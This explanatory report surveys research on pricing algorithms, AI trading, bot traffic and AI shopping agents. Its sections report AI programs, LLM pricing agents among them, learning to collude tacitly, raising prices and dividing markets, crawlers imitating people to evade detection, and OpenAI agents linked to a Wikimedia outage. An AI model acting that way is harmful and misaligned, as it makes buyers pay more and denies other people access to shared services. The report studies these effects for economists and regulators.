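Johnson and colleagues' model shows why similarity between trading programs could matter. Each trader chooses between strategies based on the last m price movements, each either up or down. There are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies, so programs that look at only a few movements have few to choose from. If there are many more traders than strategies, large groups buy or sell together by accident.

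Their formulas give the following price swings for 1,000 traders with two strategies each.

| Price movements each trader looks at | Distinct strategies | Typical price swing, in the model's units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 144–204 |
| 6 | 128 | 51–72 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 23 |

With the same number of traders, the swings are at least six times as large with 16 strategies as with 2,048. The traders don't communicate or share an owner, so they aren't making decisions jointly.

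The model leaves out most features of a real market, including limits on what each firm can hold. It also assumes that faster programs use less information, which may not be true of modern AI. It is most useful for showing that a market with many firms can still have few independent opinions.

In the model, adding traders who do the opposite of the most popular strategies makes the jumps about ten times smaller. To do this in a real market, a regulator would have to know which strategies are popular, but trading firms keep theirs secret.

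## Can pricing algorithms raise the prices people pay without an agreement?

Pricing programs can raise prices even if their owners never communicate. A program that always responds quickly to its rival's price changes gives the rival less reason to cut prices. Programs that learn by trial and error can also settle on high prices together. Most of the evidence for this learned coordination comes from simulations, while the evidence for the effect of quick responses includes data from real shops and petrol stations. In German towns and districts where two petrol stations competed, profit margins rose by an estimated 28% when both adopted pricing software, but didn't change when only one did.

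### How speed alone raises prices

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. A shop that charges p_i while its rival charges p_j sells

q_i = 1 − p_i + 0.5·p_j.

If both shops set prices at the same moment, each has to take the other's price as given. Each shop's most profitable price is then 0.5 + 0.25·p_j, where p_j is the other shop's price, and both end up charging 0.667.

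If one shop can reprice immediately after the other, using the same formula, it matches a quarter of any price change the slower shop makes. The slower shop therefore gains fewer customers than before by cutting its price and loses fewer by raising it. It does best by raising its price to 0.714, and the faster shop then charges 0.679.

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
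|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| One shop always reprices second | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| It also commits to a lasting rule | 1.062 | 0.965 | 0.447 | 0.546 |
| The shops fix prices together | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When one shop can change its prices faster than the other, both shops gain and their customers pay more. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that this happens whenever buyers treat the products as substitutes and each shop's best response to a price rise by the other is to raise its own price. In their own example, where every customer one shop loses goes to the other, the effect is much larger, and prices rise from 1 to 1.50 at the slower shop and 1.25 at the faster one.

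The slow shop has little reason to buy equally fast software, because both prices would then return to 0.667 and it would lose its small gain. In one version of Brown and MacKay's example, a shop would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become slower than its rival.

Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large American online retailers in 2018 and 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early each Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the fast ones changed prices more often than usual over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

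This pattern fits the model, but slow retailers might charge more for other reasons, such as customers who care less about price. To isolate the effect of speed, Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the data and calculated what would happen if all five retailers set prices simultaneously. They estimated that unequal speed raised average prices by 5%.

### When a fast seller can push its rival's price up

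A seller that changes prices faster than its rival can raise prices further if it also keeps the same pricing rule for a long time. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) study a program that rewards a rival for charging a high price and undercuts the rival otherwise.

For the two shops above, the fast shop's best rule of this kind is to charge 0.965 as long as the slow shop charges 1.062. If the slow shop charges anything else, the program immediately switches to its most profitable reply. The slow shop earns 0.447 by charging 1.062 and at most 0.446 by charging any other price, so it charges 1.062 even if it cares only about today's profit. The fast shop earns 0.546, more than it would by fixing prices with its rival, and buyers are slightly worse off than under price fixing.

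The fast shop also has a short-term incentive to cut its price, because it could earn more by charging 0.766 while its rival charges 1.062. The high prices last only if its owner leaves the rule alone, so commitment matters as well as speed. Because the calculation assumes an instant reaction and a permanent rule, it gives an upper limit for a program of this kind. Prices can rise even if the slow shop doesn't understand the rule. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, a rival that simply adjusted its price towards higher profit also ended up charging more.

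A court settlement among petrol retailers gives some evidence that unequal access to information raises prices. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a market where retailers shared detailed, frequent price data until the settlement cut off one of them. Competition then weakened and margins rose, because the rivals could count on the cut-off retailer to hold its price when it could no longer follow theirs closely. The settlement was meant to protect competition, so the result suggests that slowing down only one seller can have the opposite effect.

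### How programs learn to keep prices high

Pricing algorithms can learn to coordinate even when neither sets prices faster than the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers that repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The programs could not send each other messages and had no instructions to cooperate.

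Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each seller had charged. It kept a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices and a column for each price it could charge next. Each cell held an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price after that pair of last prices.

After each round, the program updated the cell it had just used. In the main experiment the formula was

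new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best value in the next row).

For example, if a cell holds 5.00, the program earns 0.30, and the best cell in the next row holds 5.20, the new value is 5.04. At first the programs chose prices at random, but over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest value. The researchers stopped a run when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 rounds.

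Ordinary competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a monopoly would have charged about 1.93. Across a wide range of settings, the programs earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit that monopoly prices would have brought. In the main experiment, they earned 85% of it with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In a typical case where both had been charging 1.78, the rival then cut its own price to about 1.54. The first program also kept its price low, and both had usually returned to their original prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

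Programs without memory, which could not respond to a price cut, set prices close to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs with memory had learned to punish price cuts. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects a cut to provoke retaliation.

### Do the programs really punish price cuts?

With mid-range settings, learning took an average of 850,000 rounds, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its program in a simulation, but the program would then learn against a simulated rival. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs.

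Whether prices rise also depends on how the programs learn. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites research in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude, and finds no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. In another study, short-sighted programs priced competitively once they also calculated what they would have earned at prices they hadn't tried.

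In the main experiments, both programs used the same method and learned together. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, though further learning restored part of it. This is a serious limitation because a real seller can't choose its competitor's software.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether the programs were punishing price cuts. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and reproduced the high prices and the response to a price cut. But when they forced a program to raise its price, its rival usually cut its own price, as it did after a price cut. In 914 of the pairs, the programs returned to their usual prices from every possible starting point, so their return after a price cut is little evidence of why they responded to it.

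Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best strategy against each trained program. It raised profits by 17.5% on average, so the supposed threat of punishment should not have stopped a seller from undercutting. The programs had never found this better strategy. This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that neither program could do better in about half of their main runs, and that the average loss was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute those figures, but they trained most of their programs on a different schedule, which may explain some of the difference.

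Buyers pay the high price whichever explanation is right, but the remedy may differ. If the programs have learned a general strategy of punishing price cuts, they could use it against any competitor. If their high prices depend on facing one particular program, changing the software at one firm could bring prices down, at least until the programs adapt to each other again.

### Sellers that use language models

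Language models weaken the objection about long training because they can set prices from written instructions immediately. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes what Fish and colleagues believe were the first experiments on whether language models collude when setting prices. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

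Sellers can also avoid competing by choosing different products. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which firms run by language models divided up several markets and specialised, without messaging one another. The paper also cites research on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

A firm can change a model's instructions at any time, so these results may not carry over from one version of a pricing agent to the next. But they show that high prices don't require a long period of joint training.

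### What happened at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this to study real prices in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had no list of the stations that had adopted the software, so they looked for a sudden, lasting change in each station's pricing behaviour, of the kind that software would cause. Most of the changes they found came at about the time the software became widely available.

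Changes in local competition could still have led stations to adopt the software, rather than the reverse. A station might buy it because it expects a nearby price war to end. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A decision for the whole brand is less likely to depend on conditions at one station, though it could still coincide with other changes the brand made.

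In their working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated the following effects on margins, the difference between a station's selling price and its costs.

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Station with no local competitor | None |
| Stations with local competitors, on average | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

A 28% rise in margins raises prices by much less than 28%. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, the rise would add about 2 cents a litre to the price at the pump.

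The software had no effect on margins at stations without competitors. If it raised margins elsewhere by predicting demand better or cutting costs, those stations should have gained too. The results for pairs of stations also count against unequal speed as the main cause, because margins should then have risen when only one station adopted the software.

The results are consistent with learned collusion, but also with two simple rules that nobody trained. In Brown and MacKay's example, the competitive price is 1. Suppose each shop's program charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both prices then settle at 1.50, which maximizes the shops' combined profit. If one shop cuts its price by 30 cents, the other automatically cuts by 10, just enough to make the first cut unprofitable.

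(Rules that follow a rival's price can also go badly wrong. On Amazon, one seller charged 0.9983 times its rival's price for a book, and the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. The price reached nearly $24 million.)

The German study is the best field evidence that pricing software can weaken competition when rivals both use it. But the researchers saw only the stations' prices, not their software, so they couldn't tell whether the programs had learned to collude or were using hand-written rules to follow rivals' prices.

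### Traders that hold back

Learning programs can also reduce competition in financial markets. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $10.00 is worth $10.12, and every 100 shares they buy push the price up by a cent. If they compete, each buys 400 shares, the price rises to $10.08, and each makes $16. If both hold back and buy 300, the price rises only to $10.06 and each makes $18. But if one buys 300, the other can make $20.25 by buying 450, so holding back is hard to sustain.

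Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders in a model of this kind with programs that learned by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs traded less aggressively and earned higher profits than they would have under competition. Other investors were worse off, and prices reflected less of what the informed traders knew. In the example, people who sold shares received 2 cents less per share.

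The programs did this in two ways. When prices clearly showed how much others were trading, the programs learned to trade heavily after a suspicious price movement, which discouraged each of them from trading more than the rest. When prices were noisier, bad luck sometimes made heavy trading look unprofitable, and the programs gave it up before testing it enough to discover the mistake. The second way resembles what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in retail pricing.

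Aaron Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that people cannot collude without an agreement or intent. This is a fair point about the word "collude", but other investors still lose money in the simulation. The more important limitation is that the Wharton study doesn't show real trading programs behaving this way.

### Who gains when people compete with pricing programs

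In laboratory experiments by Deck and Wilson, which Brown and MacKay cite, participants who used automatic price matching made more profit than those who set prices by hand. When a rival automatically matches a price cut, its customers have little reason to switch, which removes much of the reward for cutting prices.

The result doesn't necessarily mean that the programs left people who priced by hand worse off. In the earlier trading experiments, people and programs competed for a fixed total gain, but two sellers in a shop market can both gain at the buyers' expense, as the shops do in the example above.

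Programs may also be better than people at keeping prices high when a market has more sellers. Calvano and colleagues cite a review of laboratory experiments in which tacit collusion was common among two human sellers, rare among three, and almost unknown among four. With four sellers, their own programs kept more than half of the possible extra profit. In some later experiments, however, groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs, so the difference may depend on how researchers set up the market.

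In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants each built a pricing rule with help from a chatbot and could not change it once competition began. They saw on-screen warnings that aggressive price cutting could leave everyone earning less, and suggestions to return to the maximum price when prices fell too low. A software company that gave many competing shops the same advice could weaken competition even though each shop chose its own rule.

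### What the law covered in late 2026

Tacit collusion without communication is legal in most countries, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). Competition authorities generally look for an agreement between firms, and two programs that separately learn to charge high prices may leave no evidence of one. A seller that gains only from being faster than its rivals is even harder to prosecute, because it acts alone.

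American authorities therefore focused on cases where competitors used the same software or shared data through it. Their best-known target was RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026. A federal court also let a group of states continue their case against RealPage and three landlords. A Justice Department official advised companies to know what data their pricing tools use and where the results go.

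Drivers in California made a similar complaint in June. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports that they filed a proposed class action accusing petrol station operators, including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP, of using an AI pricing tool to inflate prices. These allegations do not establish that the tool raised prices.

European law offers another route because its rules on dominant firms do not require an agreement. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an article by the site's AI-assisted staff, reports that the European Commission adopted new guidelines on 3 September under which shared pricing algorithms can help show that several firms hold a dominant position together. But holding such a position is not itself illegal. The guidelines concern firms that shut out competitors and would not automatically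 cover two shops whose programs had each learned to charge more.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) proposes regulating when and how firms set prices instead of trying to prove collusion. A rule that made every seller change prices at the same time each day would remove the speed advantage in the two-shop example and bring both prices back to 0.667. It would not stop programs from learning to coordinate, since Calvano and colleagues' programs did so while setting prices simultaneously. It would also make shops slower to cut prices when their costs fell or they had unsold stock.

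## How do automated users affect people's access to the internet?

Automated traffic rarely shuts people out of the internet altogether, but it uses server capacity that they also need, and the barriers websites put up against it delay visitors and exclude some of them. People lose out most clearly in first-come, first-served ticket sales. In an experiment where AI agents traded real goods on people's behalf, people with weaker agents got worse prices. Two other studies found no clear harm to people who had no agent or chose not to use one.

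### How programs share a connection

When a connection is full, the computers sending data over it have to slow down, and each one sets its own rate with software called congestion control. The software raises the sending rate until packets, the small pieces in which data travels, start to go missing, then lowers the rate.

In a classic version called Reno, the sender limits how many packets can be in transit at once. It raises the limit by one in every round trip, which is the time a packet takes to arrive and its receipt takes to come back. When a packet goes missing, it halves the limit. Suppose this happens each time the limit reaches W. The limit then climbs from W/2 to W over W/2 round trips and averages 3W/4, so the sender transmits 3W²/8 packets for each one it loses. The fraction lost, p, is therefore 8/(3W²), and

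average rate = (3W/4)/R = (1/R) × √(3/(2p)) packets a second,

where R is the round-trip time in seconds.

If one packet in 10,000 is lost and each holds 1,500 bytes, a sender with a 100-millisecond round trip averages about 15 megabits a second. A sender with a 10-millisecond round trip averages about 147 megabits a second, because it raises its limit ten times as often. The advantage is usually smaller because packets wait in a queue at the shared connection. If the queue adds 50 milliseconds to both round trips, they become 60 and 150 milliseconds, and the nearer sender gets 2.5 times as much.

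A program can also get more of a shared link's capacity by opening several connections. If a crawler opens nine and a person's browser opens one, and all ten have the same round-trip time and loss rate, the crawler gets nine-tenths of the capacity.

CUBIC, a newer method that is the default on most computers, increases its sending rate mainly according to the time since the last lost packet, which weakens the advantage of a short round trip. BBR, another newer method, developed by Google, estimates how much the connection can carry and sends at about that rate. Its first version largely ignored lost packets, so it could keep sending while CUBIC slowed down.

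Later versions of BBR share capacity better than the first. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) reports that when the queue was short, the third version took close to its fair share against a single sender using an older algorithm, less than the first version took but more than the second. When the queue is long, the older algorithm can take the larger share. In the simulations of *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3* (2024), CUBIC dominated when the queue could hold six times as much data as the connection had in transit. *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet* (2026), which tested BBR over the Starlink satellite network, also found that the third version was less aggressive than earlier versions on downloads and took close to an equal share on uploads.

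Researchers have also trained senders by trial and error. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that one of these, Aurora, used 93% of a varying connection, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC. Aurora's training score rewarded a high rate and penalised delay and lost packets, but did not directly reward leaving room for others. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) found that all the learned senders they tested did poorly when capacity and delay kept changing, but coped well with packet loss that congestion didn't cause.

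Programs compete for network capacity, and some of them carry people's traffic, so a person's reaction time doesn't affect the outcome. When a person and a crawler download from the same website, the same server usually sends the data to both, so neither has better congestion control. The crawler gets more capacity only if it is closer to the server or opens more connections.

### How much traffic is automated

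Estimates of the automated share of internet traffic differ mostly because they count different things. Cloudflare's figure of more than half is a share of requests for the text of web pages, not of the amount of data (Hello Partner, 2026). That share was 30% nine months earlier (FlowingData, 2026). If people's requests stayed level, automated requests more than doubled in that time.

The analytics company 51Degrees counts only AI bots. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports that their visits rose by more than 60% in a year. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, also provides figures. Its staff members Petrillo and Müller described its experience in 2025 in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*.

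| Source | What it counts | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Hello Partner, from Cloudflare data | Requests for web pages, all bots | 57.2% |
| Benjamin, from 51Degrees data | Web traffic, AI bots only | 13% |
| Petrillo and Müller | Page views on Wikimedia sites, all bots | 35% |
| Petrillo and Müller | Wikimedia's most expensive traffic, all bots | 65% |

Figures for human and automated traffic depend on telling bots from people. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that after Wikimedia improved its detection, it reclassified as automated many visits from May and June 2025 that it had counted as human. The bots had imitated people to avoid detection.

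### Why crawlers cost more than readers

A person who opens a popular Wikipedia article usually gets a copy from a nearby server, called a cache, which costs Wikimedia little. A crawler tries to collect everything, including pages that hardly anyone reads. The caches often don't have those pages, so the requests go to one of two main data centres. This is why bots made up 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both percentages covered the same kind of request, a bot's request would be about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

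Petrillo and Müller report that Wikimedia's bandwidth use had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Most of the time, people won't notice. The risk is greater when news breaks, because readers rush to an article while editors keep changing it, and each change makes the cached copies out of date. Wikimedia designed its system for such surges, but steady crawling leaves less spare capacity for them, according to a Wikimedia post that The Signpost (2025) reprinted.

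A standard formula for queues shows why spare capacity matters. If requests arrive at random and a server handles them one at a time,

average response time = 1 / (capacity − requests per second).

A server that can handle 100 requests a second answers in 20 milliseconds on average when people send it 50 a second. If bots add 40 requests a second, the average rises to 100 milliseconds, and if they add 49, it rises to one second. Delay grows much faster as the server nears its limit, so a site can seem unaffected by bots until shortly before it becomes slow for everyone.

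In May 2026, people lost access to Wikimedia's Wikidata Query Service, which lets researchers, librarians and developers search a free database of facts. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). In October, Wikimedia linked the outage to agents operated by OpenAI, according to Holt's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (2026). The agents had crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service. Wikimedia said only that this traffic may have contributed, so the case doesn't establish how much of the outage the agents caused.

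Other sites report similar growth. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026), which runs a data-sharing site for aid organisations, writes that AI bot and crawler traffic almost quadrupled in 2025, while internet traffic as a whole grew by 19%. With so many automated visits, the Centre can also no longer easily tell how many people use its data, a problem that extra servers wouldn't solve.

HUMAN Security's figures, like Cloudflare's, suggest that training crawlers cause more of this load than agents doing tasks for users. Fortune (2026) reports that the crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

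### What the defences cost visitors

The mildest defence is a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages on a site that crawlers should leave alone, but which crawlers can ignore. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) cites research finding that crawlers from the major AI companies generally respected the file, but that several AI applications did not consistently do so.

Sites block visitors who look automated. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes detection software that examines a visitor's network address, browser and behaviour, and may combine them into a score. A person wrongly scored as automated loses access. For example, people who share a network address with a crawler may be blocked because of its behaviour. In Techdirt in June 2026, Tori Noble objected that blocking also stops useful programs, such as those that preserve old web pages, compare prices or collect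 evidence for journalists. Noble accepts that AI bots can slow a site or take it offline.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Improving AI has made the old ones less useful, so researchers have designed harder ones. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, in an average of 31 seconds. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%. OpenAI has released stronger models since that test, so the puzzles may now be less secure. The puzzles also slow people down. If a million visitors each had to solve one, they would spend about 8,600 hours in total, and 12,000 of them would fail the first time. Attackers can also pay people to solve the puzzles for their bots.

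A computational puzzle saves visitors that effort by giving the work to their device. The server sends random text, and the browser has to find a number that, when combined with the text, produces a code starting with, for example, four zeros. If the code uses 16 symbols, this takes about 65,000 guesses on average, but the server can check the answer in one step. A laptop that makes 100,000 guesses a second would finish in about two-thirds of a second, while an old phone that makes 10,000 would need almost seven seconds.

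Zakaria (2026) argues that this burden falls on the wrong people. Anubis, a program that many sites use to set such puzzles, gives a browser a reusable pass for solving one. A crawler can use one pass to load thousands of pages, while a person who reads two pages waits just as long for the puzzle and also drains a phone battery. The puzzle also needs JavaScript, the language that runs programs in web pages, so it excludes people whose software doesn't run it. Zakaria lists text-only browsers, news-feed readers and screen readers for blind people, although many screen readers work through an ordinary browser and would not be excluded.

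A site can reduce a crawler's advantage by limiting how many pages a visitor can load after solving each puzzle. Heavy users would then have to solve more puzzles, but ordinary readers wouldn't wait longer. Sites that use puzzles also don't need to collect personal data, as they often do when they block visitors by score. But even according to the instructions for Anubis, puzzles aren't enough by themselves.

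Charging crawlers for access puts the cost on their owners. Under Cloudflare's system, a site can answer a crawler's request with a price, and the crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay. Cloudflare's chief executive has encouraged publishers to adopt the system, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). Wikimedia keeps its content free but asks companies that use it heavily to pay for a separate service. Human visitors pay nothing in either case, but a site can charge crawlers only if it recognises them, and detection can be wrong. A crawler that successfully imitates a person gets the content for free.

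### Tickets and appointments

Websites often sell concert tickets to whoever arrives first. Suppose a concert has 5,000 tickets and each customer can buy four. A person takes a minute to choose seats and enter card details, while a program takes a second. A broker running the program on 1,250 accounts could buy every ticket before the first person finishes. With one account, the broker could buy only four tickets, even at that speed.

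When an office releases cancelled appointments without warning, programs can take them before people see them. If a slot would stay open for ten minutes and a person checks the page four times a day at random, they have about a 3% chance of seeing it. A program that checks every few seconds will always see it.

The BOTS Act, a 2016 US law, bans bypassing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, and restricts the sale of tickets bought that way. It covers large public events, so it doesn't help someone trying to book an appointment. Britain and the European Union have similar rules for tickets.

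American authorities brought several cases in 2026. In July, the broker Elite Events and Tickets agreed to pay $300,000 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC had accused the company of illegally buying and reselling millions of dollars' worth of tickets (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). If the allegations were true, the payment may have been small compared with the profits.

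A larger case followed in October against the broker REPS & Company. The FTC alleges that REPS bypassed security measures to exceed purchase limits, according to *FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics* (2026). The suit accuses REPS of using thousands of accounts, buying more than 18 million tickets and making $120 million from reselling them, according to WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026). A court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

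The FTC also accuses Ticketmaster, the largest American ticket website, of enabling brokers and profiting from their resales. In September a judge ruled that the case could proceed (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation, replied that the FTC was distorting the law to punish Ticketmaster for what outside brokers had done (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). The outcome could matter more than fines on individual brokers, because a ticket company can see patterns across accounts that a customer or regulator can't. If it earns a fee on each resale, it has less reason to act on those patterns.

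The amount bots cost concertgoers is difficult to estimate. In *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, Shearer (2026) estimates that professional resale and excessive website fees together add over $11 billion a year to American ticket prices. But that figure includes fees unrelated to bots, and brokers can also buy tickets early by hand. Shearer wants regulators to treat resale above the original price as an unfair practice, which would remove most of the reward for buying in bulk, whether by bot or by hand.

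A lottery would remove the advantage of speed, because the seller could collect requests for an hour and then draw the winners at random. In the example above, suppose 20,000 people ask for four tickets each. The broker's 1,250 accounts would then win about 6% of the tickets instead of all of them. If the broker opened 20,000 accounts, however, it would win half. The seller would therefore still need to check that each account belongs to a different person.

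### When AI agents do the shopping

If people send agents to buy things for them, a fast reply from a seller may become worth more than a good one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this using a simulated market they built at Microsoft. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or building contractor that met a list of requirements, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of their offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

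The researchers scored each purchase as

customer's gain = value of the order − price.

An order was worth twice its average price if it met every requirement and nothing otherwise. For example, a meal that usually cost $20 was worth $40. A customer who bought it for $16 gained $24, or lost $16 if the restaurant lacked the required parking.

When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

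All the models strongly preferred the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, though it was only 4.5 times in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

The researchers conclude that businesses would gain more from faster replies than from better offers. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their test, which measured the effect of arrival order but not how often a better offer lost because it came later. Taking the first of three equally good offers does the customer no harm. The losses with longer search results give the conclusion some support if, as the researchers hypothesize, they occur because an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

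The bias would seriously disadvantage a restaurant owner who answers messages by hand between orders. A rival's program could reply within a second, and the customer's agent might pay before the owner saw the request. Unlike an exchange, the market has no rule requiring the agent to favor the fastest reply. The agent could wait ten minutes and compare all the offers, which would hardly inconvenience someone planning dinner for the next day.

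The models in that study are now old, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers still strongly favour the first option. That finding concerns the order of a list, which a website can shuffle, whereas sellers can help their offers arrive earlier by buying faster software.

### Stronger agents against weaker ones

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how each person told an agent what they wanted to trade and gave it a $100 budget. The agents negotiated without further help. The company ran the market four times. One run was the real exchange, in which the agents made 186 deals. In two of the others, the company randomly gave each person either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5.

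On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less. These are large differences given the median price of $12. In one case, a broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals as fair as other people rated theirs. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Someone who haggles badly in person can see the other side's confidence, but these participants saw only a finished deal. The experiment was small and everyone in it worked for the company, so the price difference might not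 be the same size among strangers trading more valuable things.

Weak models can also make worse mistakes than overpaying by a few dollars. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that, in simulated negotiations between companies, the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts 16 to 22% of the time. Mid-range models did so less than 1% of the time, and the strongest never did. This suggests that a moderately good agent may be enough to prevent the worst losses, even if a better one still gets a better price.

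An agent can also benefit the people it deals with. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three. They traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. In one game, players could let an AI delegate take a turn for them. Groups with this option gained more in total, and players who acted for themselves gained 21.6% more when others used the delegate, because it proposed better trades.

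This result depends on how the agent bargains. In an earlier study of the same kind of game, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while programs that calculated the most profitable move bargained aggressively and often refused. A company that wanted to gain at its customers' expense could choose the more aggressive kind of agent. The "unassisted" players in Zhu and colleagues' experiment also had access to the AI, so they don't represent people who can't afford one.

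### What happens to people without an agent

People without an agent can lose out even if they never deal with someone else's, because sellers may respond to agents by changing their prices for everyone. Suppose a car rental firm breaks even by charging every customer $10 a day in fees that a careful person could avoid. If half the customers get agents that avoid the fees, the firm loses an average of $5 per customer per day and has to raise its daily rate by $5 to break even again. Customers with agents then pay $5 a day less than before, while those without pay $5 more.

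In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market in which language models played the customers, their assistants and six sellers. Half of the 200 customers received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra before the deadline. These customers spent $13.70 less a day when sellers' prices were fixed, and $8.70 less when sellers could respond. Part of that $8.70 saving came from assistants making sure that customers had a car at all, which saved them $120 in taxi fares.

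Customers without an assistant spent only $0.38 more a day, with a margin of error of $0.94, so there may have been no effect. A simpler model, with fixed rules for customers and sellers, had predicted an increase of $3.60. The results differed because sellers raised their daily rate by $4.40 but also cut or dropped their fees, which helped the people who would otherwise have paid them. In other versions of the market, people without assistants were worse or better off depending on the share of sellers' income that had come from fees.

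The finding is encouraging but may not apply to real customers. The simulated customers read the rental terms on more than 80% of days, whereas in tracking studies at most 1% of shoppers open a software licence before accepting it. Sellers might be slower to give up fees that most people never notice. The results also varied. People without assistants lost $1.71 a day in the first ten simulated markets and gained slightly in the next twenty.

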